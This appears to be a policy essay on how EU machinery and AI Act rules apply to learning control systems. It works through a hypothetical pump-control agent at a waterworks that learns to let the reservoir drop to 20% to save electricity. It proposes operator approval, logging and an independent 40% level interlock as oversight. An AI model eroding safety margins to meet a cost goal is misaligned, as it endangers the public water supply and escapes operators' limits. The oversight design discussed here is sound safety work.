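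A self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

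The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a component that keeps learning. It is less clear whether the term also covers a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze, although such a network can still make mistakes nobody predicted.

Under the law as it stood before July 2026, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the full duties of the AI Act. Most of the AI Act's provisions no longer apply directly to such AI. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, notes that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full.

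### An agent at a waterworks

Suppose a waterworks pumps drinking water into a 6,000 m³ reservoir that supplies a town with 500 m³ an hour. Operators have always kept the reservoir at least half full, which gives them six hours to respond if the pumps fail. The works installs an agent that changes the pumps' flow set point every hour to use cheap electricity at night. The agent learns to let the reservoir fall to 20% before the cheap period starts, which leaves 2.4 hours (1,200 ÷ 500). If the reservoir runs dry, hydrants may fail, and polluted groundwater can enter leaking pipes as the pressure drops.

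The example is an illustration, and neither the agencies nor the Commission discusses it.

#### Following the joint guidance

The owner would first ask whether an ordinary timer could achieve most of the saving. If not, a person could realistically approve the agent's 24 decisions a day, which would take 48 minutes at two minutes each. An operator could also approve one plan each evening.

The agent would receive copies of the readings outside the control network, and the operator would enter the approved set points. To automate this last step, the owner would need an inbound connection that accepts only a flow within the permitted range. The agent's changes would appear in the log under its own name.

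The owner might also program the PLC to start the pumps, whatever the agent has requested, whenever a separate level sensor reads below 40%, which would leave 4.8 hours of water. The works could return to its old schedule if the level fell below 45%, if the demand forecast was wrong by more than 20% for two hours, or if no new set point arrived. The emergency procedures would cover new cases, such as a large fire while the agent has let the reservoir run low.

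#### Classifying it under EU law

On the Commission's reading, the agent can fall in the infrastructure category only if the waterworks is a critical entity. Even then, whether it does depends on the agent's purpose and on what happens when the agent fails.

| What the agent does | Likely classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand for operators | Not high-risk | It resembles the Commission's examples of demand forecasting |
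| Sets pump flow to save electricity, with the separate 40% control | Probably not high-risk | Its failure alone should not empty the reservoir |
| Sets pump flow to save electricity, without that control | Uncertain | It optimises costs, but its failure could interrupt the water supply |
| Also keeps water pressure within safe limits | High-risk | Its purpose includes preventing harm |

These classifications are inferences, because none of the Commission's examples covers pump control. The uncertain case has good arguments on both sides. Under the amended Act, AI qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose is optimisation. The agent also acts directly on the infrastructure, like the traffic-light system.

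On the other hand, the Commission describes one high-risk system, a detector of heavy objects on weak bridges, as an additional safeguard that is not needed to manage the bridge. A pump controller is part of running the waterworks, so by this reasoning it is not a safety component. The supplier could also compare the agent with the imbalance forecast, which the Commission excluded despite its possible effect on the grid. That comparison is weaker because the forecast informs people, while the agent changes the flow.

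Having an operator approve each change may not keep a system from being classified as high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that human involvement does not prevent that classification under the draft guidelines. Splitting the task among several agents may not prevent it either, because the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

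A provider can claim an exemption for some systems on the Annex III list, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that makes a specific recommendation does not qualify, so an agent that recommends "reduce the flow to 300 m³ an hour" would probably not be exempt. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. But if the provider decides that the agent is not a safety component, this rule does not require it to register anything. The waterworks should therefore ask the provider for its reasoning in writing.

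The waterworks should also be careful about giving the agent new tasks. If the supplier sells the agent only to reduce electricity costs and the waterworks starts using it to keep pressure safe, the waterworks may become the provider, with all the provider's duties. The original supplier would then have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

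Even if the agent is high-risk, installing it before 2 December 2027 could exempt it. If its intended users are public authorities, which may include some municipal waterworks, it would still have to comply by 2 August 2030. The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving components would probably not apply, because the agent does not protect people from injury by the pump itself. They could apply if the pump's manufacturer added a learning system that stopped the motor when someone reached inside.

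The waterworks can install the 40% control before resolving all of this. The control makes the agent safer under either classification and strengthens the case that the agent is not a safety component.

### Objections and replies

#### Approval may be too slow or nominal

Human approval works for the waterworks because the reservoir changes over hours, but it would be too slow for a pressure surge. If a pump stops suddenly, a pressure wave moving at roughly 1,000 metres per second can travel along a 5 km main and back in about ten seconds. Simple automatic protection has to handle such surges, whether or not the waterworks uses an agent.

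Approval can also become a formality because people can reliably monitor so little. If operators accept all 8,760 hourly proposals in a year, either every proposal was sound or the operators have stopped checking. The owner could find out which by including a few bad plans in simulator exercises and counting how many the operators reject. If the operators miss most of the bad plans, the owner should rely on fixed limits and give the agent a narrower range.

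#### Operators may not see enough of their own plants

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that many industrial organisations cannot work out what happened in an incident, and that AI will make this harder. Lee also warns that pressure from boards and investors is shortening the time for testing, and that a supplier's AI service could disappear overnight. Lee is chief executive of Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial networks, so the company would benefit if owners put visibility first.

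Dragos, which sells monitoring, found that organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring may not account for all of this difference, since an organisation that pays for it may also have more security staff and better backups. But missing logs hampered investigators in Spain and Poland, who had no commercial interest in promoting monitoring.

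The joint guidance already asks for an inventory, logs and anomaly detection. Lee argues that the plant needs its basic monitoring before it installs the agent. Without records from before the installation, the owner also cannot tell whether the agent has made anything better or worse. A small waterworks may not need an expensive product for this monitoring. It could start with accurate clocks, a separate level sensor and a protected copy of its logs.

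#### Strict rules may delay safer control

Delaying approval can be dangerous, as it was in Spain, where regulators had not yet approved voltage-control rules when the 2025 blackout struck. A learning agent that could prevent accidents would do no good while it waited for approval. The European Parliament and Council partly accept the concern about cost and acknowledge that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected.

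The Act still allows some progress, because many tools that only optimise performance fall outside its high-risk category and providers may test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale if they follow its safeguards. The guidance is voluntary, so it causes no legal delay, but a careless operator can ignore it.

The exemption for existing designs could discourage improvements. Suppose a supplier discovers that its exempt pump agent handles low reservoir levels badly. A redesign might count as a significant change, ending the exemption and imposing the full high-risk duties, so the supplier would have a reason to leave the fault alone. The Commission could reduce this incentive by explaining which safety repairs a supplier can make without losing the exemption.
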